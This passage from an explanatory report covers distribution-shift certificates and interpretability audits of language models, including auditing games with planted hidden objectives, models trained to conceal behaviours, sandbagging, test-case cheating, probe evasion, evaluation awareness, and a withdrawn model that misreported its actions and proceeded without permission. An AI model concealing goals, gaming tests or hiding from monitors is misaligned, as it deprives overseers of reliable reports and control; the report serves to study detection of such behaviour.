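the best joint error of a single rule. In the toxic-dose example, λ is 0.3. A threshold in the gap makes no errors in the trial and 30 per cent at the hospital, and no other threshold has a lower total. When λ is above zero, soundness promises only that the deployment error is at most some multiple of λ, plus ε.

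Nobody can compute λ without deployment labels. To prove that the guarantee must depend on λ, Klivans and colleagues compare two worlds with the same inputs and training labels. In one, the deployment labels follow the training rule, so λ is 0. In the other, every deployment label is reversed, so any rule that is right about an input in training is wrong about it in deployment, and λ is 1. The learner receives identical data in both worlds, so it must behave identically. They call the second world contrived, and it is, but the same problem arises in the ordinary toxic-dose example, where the hospital's prescriptions look the same whether or not high doses are toxic.

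Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, sets out a standard bound that separates what a developer can measure from what has to be assumed. For any classifier h,

deployment error ≤ training error + λ + discrepancy.

For each rule in the class, we subtract the share of training inputs on which h and the rule disagree from the share of deployment inputs on which they disagree. The discrepancy is the largest of these differences. We can get the first term from labelled training data and the third from unlabelled inputs, but λ remains an assumption.

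The general theorem of Klivans and colleagues limits the error to 32λ + ε, which exceeds 100 per cent once λ is above about 3 per cent. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) reduced the limit to λ + ε plus the lowest training error in the class, and Stavropoulos reduced it to λ + ε. These tighter limits help only a developer who has some reason to think that λ is small.

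### Rules with many inputs

A halfspace multiplies each number in an input by a weight, adds up the results, and answers yes if the total reaches a cut-off. Counting inputs in the disagreement region works efficiently for Gaussian inputs if the cut-off is zero, but it can fail badly otherwise.

Suppose each input has 100 independent Gaussian coordinates, the weight vector has length 1, and the cut-off is 10. Fewer than one training input in 10²¹ is labelled yes, so the training labels are all no, and halfspaces pointing in every direction fit them. For roughly half of all inputs, some of these halfspaces give the label yes and others give no. The check would therefore reject even if nothing had changed, although a model that always answered no would almost never be wrong.

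Klivans and colleagues deal with such cases by matching moments, which are the averages of the inputs and of their products. The learner rejects if any low-degree moment differs noticeably between training and deployment, and otherwise fits a low-degree polynomial to the training data. This works if every rule in the class lies everywhere between two polynomials that are close together on average in training. The squared distance between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on the moments. If the moments match, the two polynomials are still close in deployment, and the true rule is still between them.

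The method can require a lot of computation. For 100 inputs, there are about 4.6 million moments up to degree 4. For all halfspaces on Gaussian inputs, the required degree grows roughly as 1/ε², so an error of 10 per cent takes a degree of about 100, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. When λ is zero, Klivans and colleagues combine moments with disagreement regions, which reduces the required degree to about log(1/ε), or roughly 2.3 for the same error, again ignoring constants.

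For some classes, any certifying learner needs impractically many examples. One is the class of convex sets, which contain the whole line segment between any two of their points. Klivans and colleagues prove that, with d Gaussian inputs, any certifying learner for this class needs at least 2^(0.04d) examples from training or deployment once d is large enough. At d = 1,000, that would be about a trillion examples.

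Nearly all the positive results assume a well-behaved training distribution. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that efficient certificates need some such assumption even for halfspaces, unless a learning problem that theorists have long believed to be hard turns out to be easy. But they also show that a learner can certify halfspaces efficiently for every training distribution if, before seeing the deployment inputs, it can ask for the correct label of any input it chooses.

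### Guarantees for single answers

Rejecting a whole deployment because of a few doubtful inputs is often wasteful. In *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) study learners that guarantee their answers on some inputs and abstain on the rest. The learner considers every rule in a given class that fits the training data. If all these rules give the same answer to an input, that answer must be right, provided the true rule is in the class. If two of them disagree, either could be the true rule, so no learner could guarantee an answer. The method therefore certifies as many inputs as any method can.

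In the drug example, the learner would guarantee its predictions for doses of 0.2 and 0.9 and abstain at 0.5.

Balcan and colleagues call a prediction robustly reliable if it comes with a radius within which tampering cannot make it wrong. For a recorded dose of 0.9, the radius is 0.3. If someone changed the record by less than 0.3, the original dose was above 0.6, where the prediction of improvement is still correct.

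The guarantees for single answers also hold when the inputs come from a new distribution, even one that shares no inputs with training, but the new distribution affects how often the learner can give them. Suppose that the rules that differ from the true one on at most 1 per cent of training inputs disagree with one another on only 5 per cent of deployment inputs. A learner with enough data to narrow the class down to these rules can then usually certify about 95 per cent of its deployment answers.

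The learner can certify answers beyond the training data only because of the class of rules it assumes. It would certify that a patient on a dose of 1.2 will improve, although nobody in the trial took that much. If high doses are toxic, the certified answer is wrong. Balcan and colleagues also describe a more cautious version for when no rule fits perfectly, which requires agreement among all rules with a training error of at most ν. A larger ν protects against more label errors but makes the learner abstain more often.

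This approach would guarantee almost nothing for large neural networks, because they can fit almost any label on an unfamiliar input. Balcan and colleagues leave open how to run their method efficiently for neural networks of any size.

### Certifying somebody else's classifier

The learners described so far train their own classifier, but a developer usually has one already. Chandrasekaran and colleagues separate training from testing, partly for users of large pretrained models. Their test takes a finished classifier and a sample of unlabelled deployment inputs, and accepts only if the discrepancy is small. For classes that moment matching can handle, the classifier may come from any learner and need not belong to the class. The intended rule must still be in the class or close to a rule in it.

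Suppose the hospital buys a model that predicts improvement only for doses from 0.5 to 1. The model agrees with the 0.5 threshold on every dose in the trial but disagrees on the 30 per cent of prescriptions above 1, so the discrepancy is at least 0.3 and the test rejects the model. If the true rule is a threshold, the test detects an unintended solution without anyone having to describe it, but if high doses are toxic, the test rejects a model that was right.

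Some of these tests also accept harmless shifts. For rules that combine several halfspaces, one test mainly checks whether too many deployment inputs lie close to the classifier's boundary. It runs in time polynomial in all the relevant quantities, but it requires a training method known to place the boundary close to the true one.

### Small neural networks

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends certificates to tasks in which the true rule is roughly a neural network that outputs a number. Error is the square root of the average squared mistake. If the algorithm accepts, its deployment error is at most the lowest training error of any network in the class plus λ and ε.

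The table gives running times for training inputs that lie within a ball of radius 1. The number of inputs is d, k is the number of units in the first hidden layer, t is the number of layers of weights, and the labels lie between −M and M. The constant c differs from row to row, and in the last row it hides a logarithmic factor.

| Network | Running time |
| --- | --- |
| One hidden layer of sigmoid (S-shaped) units | Polynomial in d, M and 1/ε |
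| A single ReLU, which outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise | Polynomial in d and M, times 2^(c/ε) |
| Several layers of sigmoid units | Polynomial in d and M, times 2^(c·(log 1/ε)^(t−1)) |
| Several layers of any units whose output never changes faster than their input | Polynomial in d and M, times 2^(c·k√k·2^(t−1)/ε) |

These running times match the best known for learning the same networks without any shift, so certification adds little running time. But the running time in the last row grows very fast. With 10 units in the first hidden layer, three layers of weights and ε = 0.1, the final factor has about 380 digits if c is 1. The algorithms also cover unbounded training inputs whose extreme values are rare enough, but then the running time is d raised to a power that grows with k. All the results treat the size of the network's weights as a constant. In the bounded case, the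 training distribution must also meet a technical condition that stops a few unusual inputs from dominating the averages. The deployment inputs can have any distribution.

The algorithm draws reference examples from both distributions, measures how similar a new input is to each, and predicts a weighted sum of the similarities, using weights fitted to the training labels. It doesn't train a network, but some other set of weights would approximate the unknown network that does well on both distributions. If a is the difference between the two sets of weights, the average squared difference between the two predictors is aᵀΦa in training and aᵀΦ′a in deployment, where the matrices Φ and Φ′ contain average products of similarities.

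We don't know the good weights and so can't know a, so the algorithm computes the largest ratio of aᵀΦ′a to aᵀΦa over every a. It accepts only if that ratio is at most slightly above 1. If it accepts, a predictor that is close to the good one in training must also be close to it in deployment. As with the doses in the gap, the check covers every possible rival without having to identify any of them.

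### The distance to large language models

None of these theorems comes close to covering a large language model, mainly because it is hard to find a suitable class of rules. To certify that a model answers questions helpfully and honestly, we would need a class that contains that behaviour but is narrow enough for the training data to determine most of the answers. A class broad enough for us to safely assume it contains the behaviour will usually be too broad for the data to do that.

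Stavropoulos makes this trade-off precise. Let m be the largest number of inputs on which the class can match random labels noticeably better than chance. A certificate then takes between about √m and m examples, apart from factors that depend on ε and δ. If m were a trillion, that would be roughly a million to a trillion examples. These bounds don't include computing time, and the efficient algorithms also require training inputs with a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian, which we wouldn't expect text to have.

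The need for deployment inputs is less of an obstacle. A company that has recorded conversations with its previous model already has a reasonable sample. The check needs no labels, so the company could repeat it on new inputs after release. If people began to use the model differently, the certificate would no longer hold, but the repeated check might detect the change.

Certificates may be more useful for small components of a system. A linear classifier that uses a language model's activations to detect malicious prompts is a halfspace, although its inputs may not follow a distribution that the theorems allow. Fomin found that classifiers built on activations lost accuracy on held-out datasets. A check of this kind could detect the problem if the loss occurs because several halfspaces fit the training data, but it could accept the classifier anyway if λ is large because no single halfspace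 works for every source of prompts.

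## Interpretability audits of the trained model

An interpretability audit examines the rule that training produced, so unlike a certificate, it doesn't need an assumed class of rules. A trained model's weights determine its output on every possible input, so they must contain whatever rule it follows. An auditor who can read the weights, or the activations they produce on ordinary inputs, might therefore recognise a bad rule without finding the inputs that trigger it.

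Interpretability audits would help most where testing fails. No tester knows the two prime factors of RSA-2048, so testing can't show how a model behaves when given them. But a model that behaves differently when given them must contain some computation that multiplies numbers in its input and checks the product, and an auditor might notice it. An audit might also distinguish two models that behave identically in a test, which is why Santos-Grueiro recommended looking inside them.

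### What the tools take in and give out

| Tool | Takes in | Gives out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe | Activations on examples that somebody has labelled, such as honest and dishonest answers | A score for any new input |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations on a large body of text | The features active at each point in a text |
| Logit lens | Activations from a middle layer | The words the model would favour if its computation stopped there |
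| Activation oracle | Activations and a question in English | An answer in English, from a language model trained to interpret activations |
| Gradient attribution | One input and the model's output | A score for how much each part of the input affects the output |
| Activation steering | A prompt and a direction to add to the activations | The model's altered answer |
| Introspection adapter | A fine-tuned model and a question about its habits | The model's description of its own behaviour |

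The simplest probe is a linear classifier, like the ones Fomin trained to detect malicious prompts. People have to label the examples it learns from, so a probe can detect only what they have thought of.

A sparse autoencoder is trained without labels. It takes the model's activations at one point in a text, converts them into a longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and tries to reconstruct the original activations from that list. Each position in the list is a feature. A person or a language model reads passages in which a feature is active and gives it a name, such as "criticism of government". An auditor can then look through the active features for anything odd without knowing in advance what to look for. But the name is a guess and may not fit the feature's role in other kinds of text.

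Activation steering changes the model's computation instead of only reading it. The activation-based forecasts made before training also used steering. An auditor might build an honesty vector the way researchers build persona vectors, add it to the model's activations while the model answers, and see whether the model admits to anything.

### The hidden-objectives game

To test whether such tools work, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. The best-known attempt is the blind auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025). They trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that objective.

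*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how another team rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. That team used made-up documents, demonstrations of the behaviour, and preference training that discouraged the model from disclosing its objective. The rebuilt model has 52 habits that all serve this hidden objective.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams in the original game found the objective. One successful method was inspecting the features of a sparse autoencoder. But the study also used methods that need no access to the model's internals, such as having the model write the user's next message or continue raw text. The result therefore shows that auditors can find a concealed objective, but not that they need to look inside the model to do it.

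Four teams and one model are also too few to estimate a success rate. Even if the teams had been a random sample of auditors, three successes out of four would be compatible with a true rate from about 19 to 99 per cent. And people can't play the game again once they know the answer.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues made the auditing game repeatable by replacing the human auditors with a language model. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a subtle loyalty to Russia's interests, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They trained each behaviour into some models with conversations that demonstrate it and into others with synthetic documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, some only by imitating evasive answers and others with an added penalty for confessing. This produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

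The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was correct. The team ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

| Extra tool | Successful audits (per cent) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5 |
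| Raw text completion, with a helper model | 58.0 |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2 |
| Fixing the opening words of the answer, with a helper model | 51.6 |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0 |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

The helper model generated many varied prompts, ran them and returned the results. None of the top three tools requires access to activations. Across five tools that require it, the average success rate rose from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that were trained with documents and received the weaker training against confessions. On the corresponding models trained with demonstrations, it stayed at about 34 per cent. When training had also penalised confessions, these tools made the auditor slightly less successful than with chat alone.

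Models trained on demonstrations seem closer than models trained on documents to the case a developer worries about, in which the model has learned an unintended solution. A model trained on documents has read a description of its own behaviour, and a tool may only have to recover that description. The CoinRun agents had no description of "run to the right-hand end", and GPT-4.1 had learned its nineteenth-century persona from bird names alone. When models trained on demonstrations were also penalised for confessing, audits succeeded only 22.2 per cent of the time on average, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

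Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the auditor. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that handled only the test cases. The sparse autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the auditor kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty misled the auditor, because the steered models often admitted to misbehaviour they didn't have.

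In one small-scale case, an interpretability audit found a behaviour without the auditor having to suspect it beforehand. A model trained with documents was sceptical of regulating AI, but only when a user brought up specific legislation. With chat alone, the auditor identified this in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features related to AI governance and criticism of governments, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 runs. However, raw text completion with a helper succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model, so reading the activations was neither necessary nor the most effective method.

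### Training a model to report what it learned

Shenoy and colleagues tried to make models describe their own habits. Their method has four steps:

1. Make many copies of a starting model and fine-tune each to have a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks or adding errors when asked to correct spelling.
2. Train one adapter, a small set of additional weights, on all the copies together. With the adapter attached, each copy should answer questions such as whether it has any unusual characteristics by describing its own behaviour.
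3. Train the adapter further to prefer accurate reports over invented ones.
4. Attach it to a new fine-tuned version of the same starting model and ask the same kind of question.

The main adapter was trained using nearly 600 fine-tuned copies. Shenoy and colleagues report that AuditBench's auditor succeeded in 59 per cent of audits with the adapter, 53 per cent with the next-best tool and 44 per cent with the best tool that uses activations. The adapter's lead may be smaller, because Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0 per cent for raw text completion with a helper. When asked directly, the models with the adapter attached correctly described their planted behaviour at least once in 50 of 56 cases.

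The adapter also worked on behaviours unlike those used to train it. Nine models had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher, while behaving normally in plain text. Shenoy and colleagues had another model condense the adapter's reports into five guesses, which included a correct one in 57.8 per cent of attempts. The reports described a willingness to comply with harmful requests but never mentioned the cipher. The result is encouraging because a tester who didn't know the cipher would have been very unlikely to trigger the behaviour.

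The results for the rebuilt hidden-objective model were more mixed. With the adapter, its answers to 100 general questions revealed 16 of its 52 habits, compared with 2 without it, but never the objective behind them. Someone who knew only those 16 habits could train them away and leave the objective in place.

A serious weakness is that the adapter often describes the behaviours it was trained to report even when a model doesn't have them. In one experiment, 33.0 per cent of reports from two sandbagging models mentioned something like sandbagging, but so did 15.8 per cent of reports from models with other planted behaviours. A single such report therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is sandbagging, which would raise a 10 per cent chance to about 19 per cent.

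The adapter is also less sensitive to behaviours that the starting model already had when the adapter's training began. Shenoy and colleagues tested two behaviours both ways, and the rate of correct reports fell from 22 to 8 per cent for one and from 26 to 10 per cent for the other. A developer would therefore have more reason to trust the adapter on the effects of fine-tuning than on anything inherited from pretraining.

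### What an audit adds to behavioural tests

In AuditBench, an auditor with a sparse autoencoder can still chat with the model, so the autoencoder may contribute little to the auditor's success. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate the effect of the autoencoder from that of chatting. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten fields such as brand and year. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of these fields. An agent saw a model's decisions on ten cases and had to predict its decisions on 90 others.

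Some models had also learned to give a true explanation of their decisions, some had learned to give a false one that cited irrelevant fields, and some gave no explanation. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| Added to the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own words | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
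| Gradient attribution (best version) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing, which maps paths of influence between features | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the explanations were true, asking the model worked better than any tool. When they were false or missing, gradient attribution added about 4 to 5 points, and the other tools gave no reliable improvement. Zhong and colleagues think this is because gradients measure how much a field affects the decision, while the other tools mostly detect which field is present. For example, a model may represent a car's colour clearly but ignore it when deciding.

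They also prove a limit on the benefit. Let Y be the model's decision on a new case, and let I be the information that the tool's output adds about Y, in natural-logarithm units, for someone who already has the new case, the test results and any explanation. The tool can then raise the accuracy of the best possible predictions by at most

√(I / 2).

If I is zero, the audit adds nothing, however accurately it describes the model. A gain of 5 percentage points requires I to be at least 0.005. The limit is also why an audit helps most when there are few tests. With three example decisions instead of ten, the advantage of gradient attribution grew to about 10 points in the groups with no explanation or a false one.

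Gradient attribution was more useful for finding out which fields mattered than for predicting decisions. Zhong and colleagues scored the agents from 0 to 100 on naming the right fields and no others, and the tool raised the score from 61.6 to 78.4 in the group without explanations. This may be the more valuable result for a developer, because an audit is mainly useful for suggesting what to test. Someone who learns that a shape classifier responds to colour can write the stress test with the blue square, and the model's output on that test is much better evidence than the attribution score.

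### Planted behaviours and natural ones

All these success rates were measured on behaviours that researchers planted, usually by intensive training on a narrow set of examples, which may leave traces that are unusually easy to read. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They gave models with about a billion parameters one of three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines in any military context. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often.

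The auditor's success depended heavily on how the model had learned the habit. With an activation oracle, the auditor identified the habit 41.1 per cent of the time on average in models trained directly, but only 16.3 per cent of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. The rate was 10.8 per cent when the data for a normal stage of preference training included the habit. This last method most resembles how an unintended habit might arise in practice, so success rates from narrowly trained models are probably too optimistic.

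The best results also came from comparing the altered model with a reference model that lacked the habit. A company that fine-tunes an existing model can use the original model as the reference, but it has no reference for a preference that pretraining had already produced.

Planting a behaviour can also make a model harder to interpret. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that many models with planted behaviours had lost some general ability. They retrained 80 of Zhong and colleagues' models by a gentler method that recovered much of that ability. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general ability recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the logit lens did badly in Zhong and colleagues' experiment partly because the models were damaged. A success rate measured on planted behaviours could therefore be too high or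 too low for natural ones, and a developer can't correct it without knowing which.

### Whether a feature predicts behaviour elsewhere

If an audit does find something, the auditor still has to infer what it will do on inputs unlike those used in the audit, which is the original problem again. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a translation model whose training data contain male doctors but no female doctors or other men. An auditor finds a neuron that is active whenever the model chooses a masculine word. The neuron may represent "doctor", in which case the model infers sex from profession, or "male", in which case it doesn't. Both descriptions fit every training example, just as "red" and "square" both describe the red squares. To decide between them, the auditor needs an example with a female doctor or a man with another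 job.

Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability could nevertheless be a form of evaluation if its claims were falsifiable by experiment, reproducible across repeated analyses and different data, and predictive of what the model will do under untested conditions. For example, an auditor who found that a model's representations of sex and profession were entangled could predict that the model would have trouble with female doctors before anyone had tested for it.

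This is an argument for a research programme, and the evidence is mixed. In its favour, Lee and colleagues cite work on neighbourhood invariance, a measure of how little a model's response changes when its input is slightly altered, which remained useful off-distribution where other methods failed. They also cite a feature associated with refusing harmful requests, which a sparse autoencoder found in chat-formatted text but which didn't carry over to ordinary web text. None of the four families of methods they rate, which include probes and sparse autoencoders, meets all three standards.

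Better experimental evidence comes from Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n. Two rules fit all the training data:

- **Equal count:** answer yes if o(n) = c(n).
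- **Nesting:** answer yes if o(n) = c(n) and also o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j.

The two rules give different answers for the string `())(()`. It has three brackets of each kind, but its first three symbols include two closing brackets and only one opening bracket. Strings like this never occurred in training. All 270 models were at least 99 per cent accurate on ordinary test data, but their answers on these strings varied, and most followed one rule or the other.

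Li and colleagues then examined the models' attention on ordinary strings only. Attention is the set of weights a transformer uses to combine information from different positions. In some models, part of the network gave consistently different weight to positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Models with this pattern were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the unfamiliar strings. A similar method worked for 79 models that turned English statements into questions.

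Internal patterns on familiar inputs predicted behaviour on unfamiliar ones, which is what people hope interpretability audits can do on a larger scale. The result is an exception to the ratings by Lee and colleagues, who mark attention as failing all three standards. But the researchers had built the task around two known rules, and they needed many similar models to confirm that the pattern was predictive. A third group of models answered yes to unfamiliar strings whenever the string began with an opening bracket. These models had only one layer, and no one-layer model had the attention pattern, so the pattern's absence could not show whether a model had learned this rule or the equal-count rule.

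The experiment also complicates a common check on an interpretation, disabling the mechanism to see whether the behaviour changes. Disabling one version of the attention pattern made models worse at the nesting rule, as expected, but disabling another version made them better at it. The second version predicted use of the rule even though it interfered with it. Disabling attention patterns lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by an average of only 0.6 per cent, but it could substantially change the answers to unfamiliar ones. An auditor who runs this check only on familiar inputs could therefore dismiss a mechanism that affects behaviour on unfamiliar ones.

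### What a clean audit is worth

A clean audit is good evidence only if the audit would probably have found any problem that existed. Suppose 20 per cent of models have a hidden bad behaviour, and an audit detects 59 per cent of these and never raises a false alarm. A model that passes then has a 9 per cent chance of being bad. At the 22.2 per cent detection rate for AuditBench's hardest models, the chance is 16 per cent, only slightly lower than the 20 per cent before the audit. Lowering it to 1 per cent would require an audit that detects about 96 per cent of bad behaviours.

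Even these figures overstate how well the audits work. Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, and the auditor knows this and gets ten guesses. The benchmark therefore measures how often an auditor misses a behaviour, but not how often it would wrongly flag a harmless model. A developer auditing a new model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and would have to investigate all ten guesses.

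Auditors have missed some planted behaviours with every method they tried. The two sandbagging models that Shenoy and colleagues tested came from an earlier auditing game, in which ten detection methods, including probes and further training, failed to identify them reliably. A developer who did not know that the sandbagging had been planted might have taken ten negative results as strong reassurance.

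A clean probe reading is even weaker evidence if developers have trained the model against that probe. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), training against a fixed probe could bring the training loss to zero while the model kept complying with harmful requests. New probes fitted from scratch still detected the harmfulness. A developer who uses a probe in training therefore needs a different one for the audit.

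Measuring an audit's miss rate well would take many more planted behaviours than the 14 shared by AuditBench's 56 models. If an audit found the behaviour in all 56 models, and each were an independent case, we could be 95 per cent confident that it would miss at most about 5 per cent of similar cases. But if the kind of behaviour determines whether the audit succeeds, there are only 14 independent cases, and the limit rises to about 19 per cent. Both limits apply to unintended solutions that arise naturally only if those are about as easy to find as the planted behaviours.

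## Combining the checks and revising the specification

An interpretability audit that misses 30 per cent of bad models is weak evidence on its own, but a developer can run other checks alongside it. A second check helps to the extent that it catches the bad models the audit missed.

### Two passes

Suppose 200 of 1,000 models are inadequate, and each of two checks misses 30 per cent of inadequate models and never fails an adequate one. The first check passes all 800 adequate models and 60 inadequate ones, so a model that passes has a 7.0 per cent chance of being inadequate (60/860), down from 20 per cent.

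If the two checks miss models independently, the second passes 18 of the remaining 60, and the chance falls to 2.2 per cent (18/818). If both miss the same 60 models, the second pass adds nothing and the chance stays at 7.0 per cent. Most pairs of checks probably fall somewhere in between. Let c be the share of the first check's misses that the second check also misses. After two passes, the chance of inadequacy is

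0.06c / (0.06c + 0.8),

which is 4.3 per cent when c is 0.6.

A less accurate second check can therefore be more useful than a more accurate one. If the second check misses half of all inadequate models, independently of the first, a model that passes both has a 3.6 per cent chance of being inadequate. The chance stays at 7.0 per cent if the second check is more accurate but repeats the first one's misses.

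With three independent checks, the chance that a passing model is inadequate would fall to 0.7 per cent. But if 5 per cent of inadequate models have a fault that no check can detect, ten of the 1,000 models will always pass, and the chance can't fall below 1.2 per cent (10/810) however many checks the developer adds.

More checks also produce more false alarms. If each of five independent checks wrongly fails 5 per cent of adequate models, about 23 per cent of adequate models will fail at least one. A developer who blocks every model that fails any check will often retrain adequate models.

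### Why checks miss the same cases

Checks designed from the same list of suspected failures tend to miss the same problems. Suppose a team's list covers 70 per cent of the ways its model could prove inadequate. For each item, the team makes a forecast from the training data, writes a stress test and trains a probe. Even if all three methods work perfectly on everything listed, they all miss the other 30 per cent, so the second and third add nothing to the first. A team working from Chen and colleagues' 16 failure modes could have applied all three methods to the bird-name data without checking which year the model treated as the present.

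The misses can share other causes. If the same language model judges the results of two tests, both will miss whatever that judge fails to recognise. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could pass many behavioural tests on unrelated subjects. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that every model it tested could reliably distinguish the institute's evaluation scenarios from deployment data when prompted to.

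A second check should therefore get its candidate failures from a different source. Random samples of recorded conversations, disagreements between repeated training runs, and searches of preference data for unexpected features all produce candidates that nobody had to list in advance. All three still depend on a person or a judge model to identify the bad behaviour once it appears.

Developers could estimate the overlap by running both checks on the same models with planted faults. If each check misses 30 of 100 models, both would miss about nine of the same models if their misses were independent. If both miss 25 of the same models, the chance of inadequacy after two passes is 5.9 per cent instead of 2.2. But researchers choose planted faults from a list too, so this measurement leaves out faults nobody has thought of.

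Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) combines several kinds of evidence to assess Claude Mythos Preview, including an alignment audit, monitoring of the training data, pilot use inside the company and experience with earlier models. Anthropic describes its sources as "often independent". This is plausible for some of them, since a review of training data and a record of real use can fail for different reasons.

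The miss rates are harder to establish. Before training, Anthropic checked its training environments for ways to earn reward by cheating. It found and fixed many problems but missed some, and it had not measured how well the process worked. Without a miss rate for each check and some estimate of the overlap, we can't do the arithmetic above, and the overall conclusion has to rest on judgement.

### What a fail does to the evidence

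In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes Wall Street Journal reporting that the model was less honest about which actions it had taken and continued tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hoped to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning.

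A developer whose specification fails the check will revise it, retrain the model and repeat the check. But passing on the second attempt is weaker evidence than passing on the first, partly because the revised specification is less likely to be adequate to begin with. If the check never raises false alarms, the failed version was inadequate, and the revision may not have fixed the cause. If the revision has an even chance of success and the check misses 30 per cent of bad models, a revised specification that passes still has a 23 per cent chance of being inadequate.

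The check may also have become less sensitive. A developer who adds the failed test inputs to the training data can teach the model to handle those inputs without changing the rule it uses elsewhere. In the coloured-shapes example, a colour-first learner corrected with a blue square could pass a repeat of the blue-square test and still accept red circles. If such revisions raise the miss rate from 30 to 80 per cent, a specification that passes has a 44 per cent chance of being inadequate.

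### Reusing a test

Testing many versions of a model on the same test makes a pass less reliable, even if the developer never trains on the test. A model with a 1 per cent error rate has about a 5 per cent chance of passing a test of 299 random inputs. If 20 successive versions all have that error rate and err on unrelated inputs, there is about a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes and the developer releases it.

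A larger test largely solves this problem. With 597 inputs, each version's chance of passing by luck is at most 0.25 per cent, so the chance that any of 20 versions passes by luck is at most 5 per cent. This bound holds even if the developer revises the specification after every failure, as long as the tester reports only that the version failed. The developer's next revision is then the same whichever inputs caused the failure, so no version is adapted to particular test inputs.

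If the developer sees which inputs failed, the next version of the specification can depend on those inputs, and the bound no longer applies. In the extreme case, a model could store all 597 correct answers and be wrong about everything else. Developers usually need to read the failures to find out what to fix, but doing so makes the test less useful for certifying the revised version.

The damage varies in practice. Miller and colleagues found that image models' accuracy on newly collected photographs closely followed their accuracy on a standard test set, even though researchers had long used such test sets to choose between designs. Choosing models by a single score therefore seems to do less harm than the worst case allows. Training directly against a check can do much more harm. In the earlier experiment with a fixed probe, the trained model satisfied the probe but was not safe.

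According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's training guidelines recommend that the automated graders used in training should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. Otherwise training could teach the model to write reasoning that satisfies the graders, and people who monitor that reasoning for misbehaviour would lose a source of evidence.

The simplest protection is to keep some tests unused until the end. The developer can study failures on the other tests freely, then run the reserved set once on the version intended for release. If that version fails and the developer reads the results, the reserved set becomes another development set, and the next version needs a new reserved set. The reserved tests should also come from a different source than the development tests. New questions about the same suspected failures would detect memorised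 answers but would still miss failures the developer had not suspected.

### Tracing a failure to its training examples

Revision is easier if the developer can find the examples that caused the failure. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a method for finding them and a case of failure that nobody had deliberately planted.

OLMo 2 7B, an open model, went through preference training on about 378,000 pairs of answers, each with one accepted and one rejected. Before this training, the model refused certain harmful requests. Afterwards, it still refused them on their own but often complied when they came with a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words.

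The method compares the change in the model's behaviour with the change that each training pair encourages:

1. Collect 150 prompts that the earlier model refuses and the later one answers. Run both answers through the earlier model, subtract the average activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer, and average the differences over all the prompts. Call the result v.
2. For each training pair, subtract the average activations for the rejected answer from those for the accepted one. Call the result d.
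3. Rank the pairs by the cosine of the angle between v and d, which is close to 1 if a pair pushes the model in the direction it actually moved.

In the pairs that ranked highest, the accepted answer complied with a crude or harmful request and the rejected answer refused. Goodfire removed the top 30,000 pairs, about 8 per cent of the data, and repeated the preference training. Harmful answers fell by 63 per cent on 120 prompts from real conversations. These prompts were separate from the 150 used to build v. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on those pairs reduced harmful answers by 78 per cent but slightly lowered performance in mathematics. Twenty language models had generated the answers in the dataset, and removing the data from the worst four reduced harmful answers by 84 per cent.

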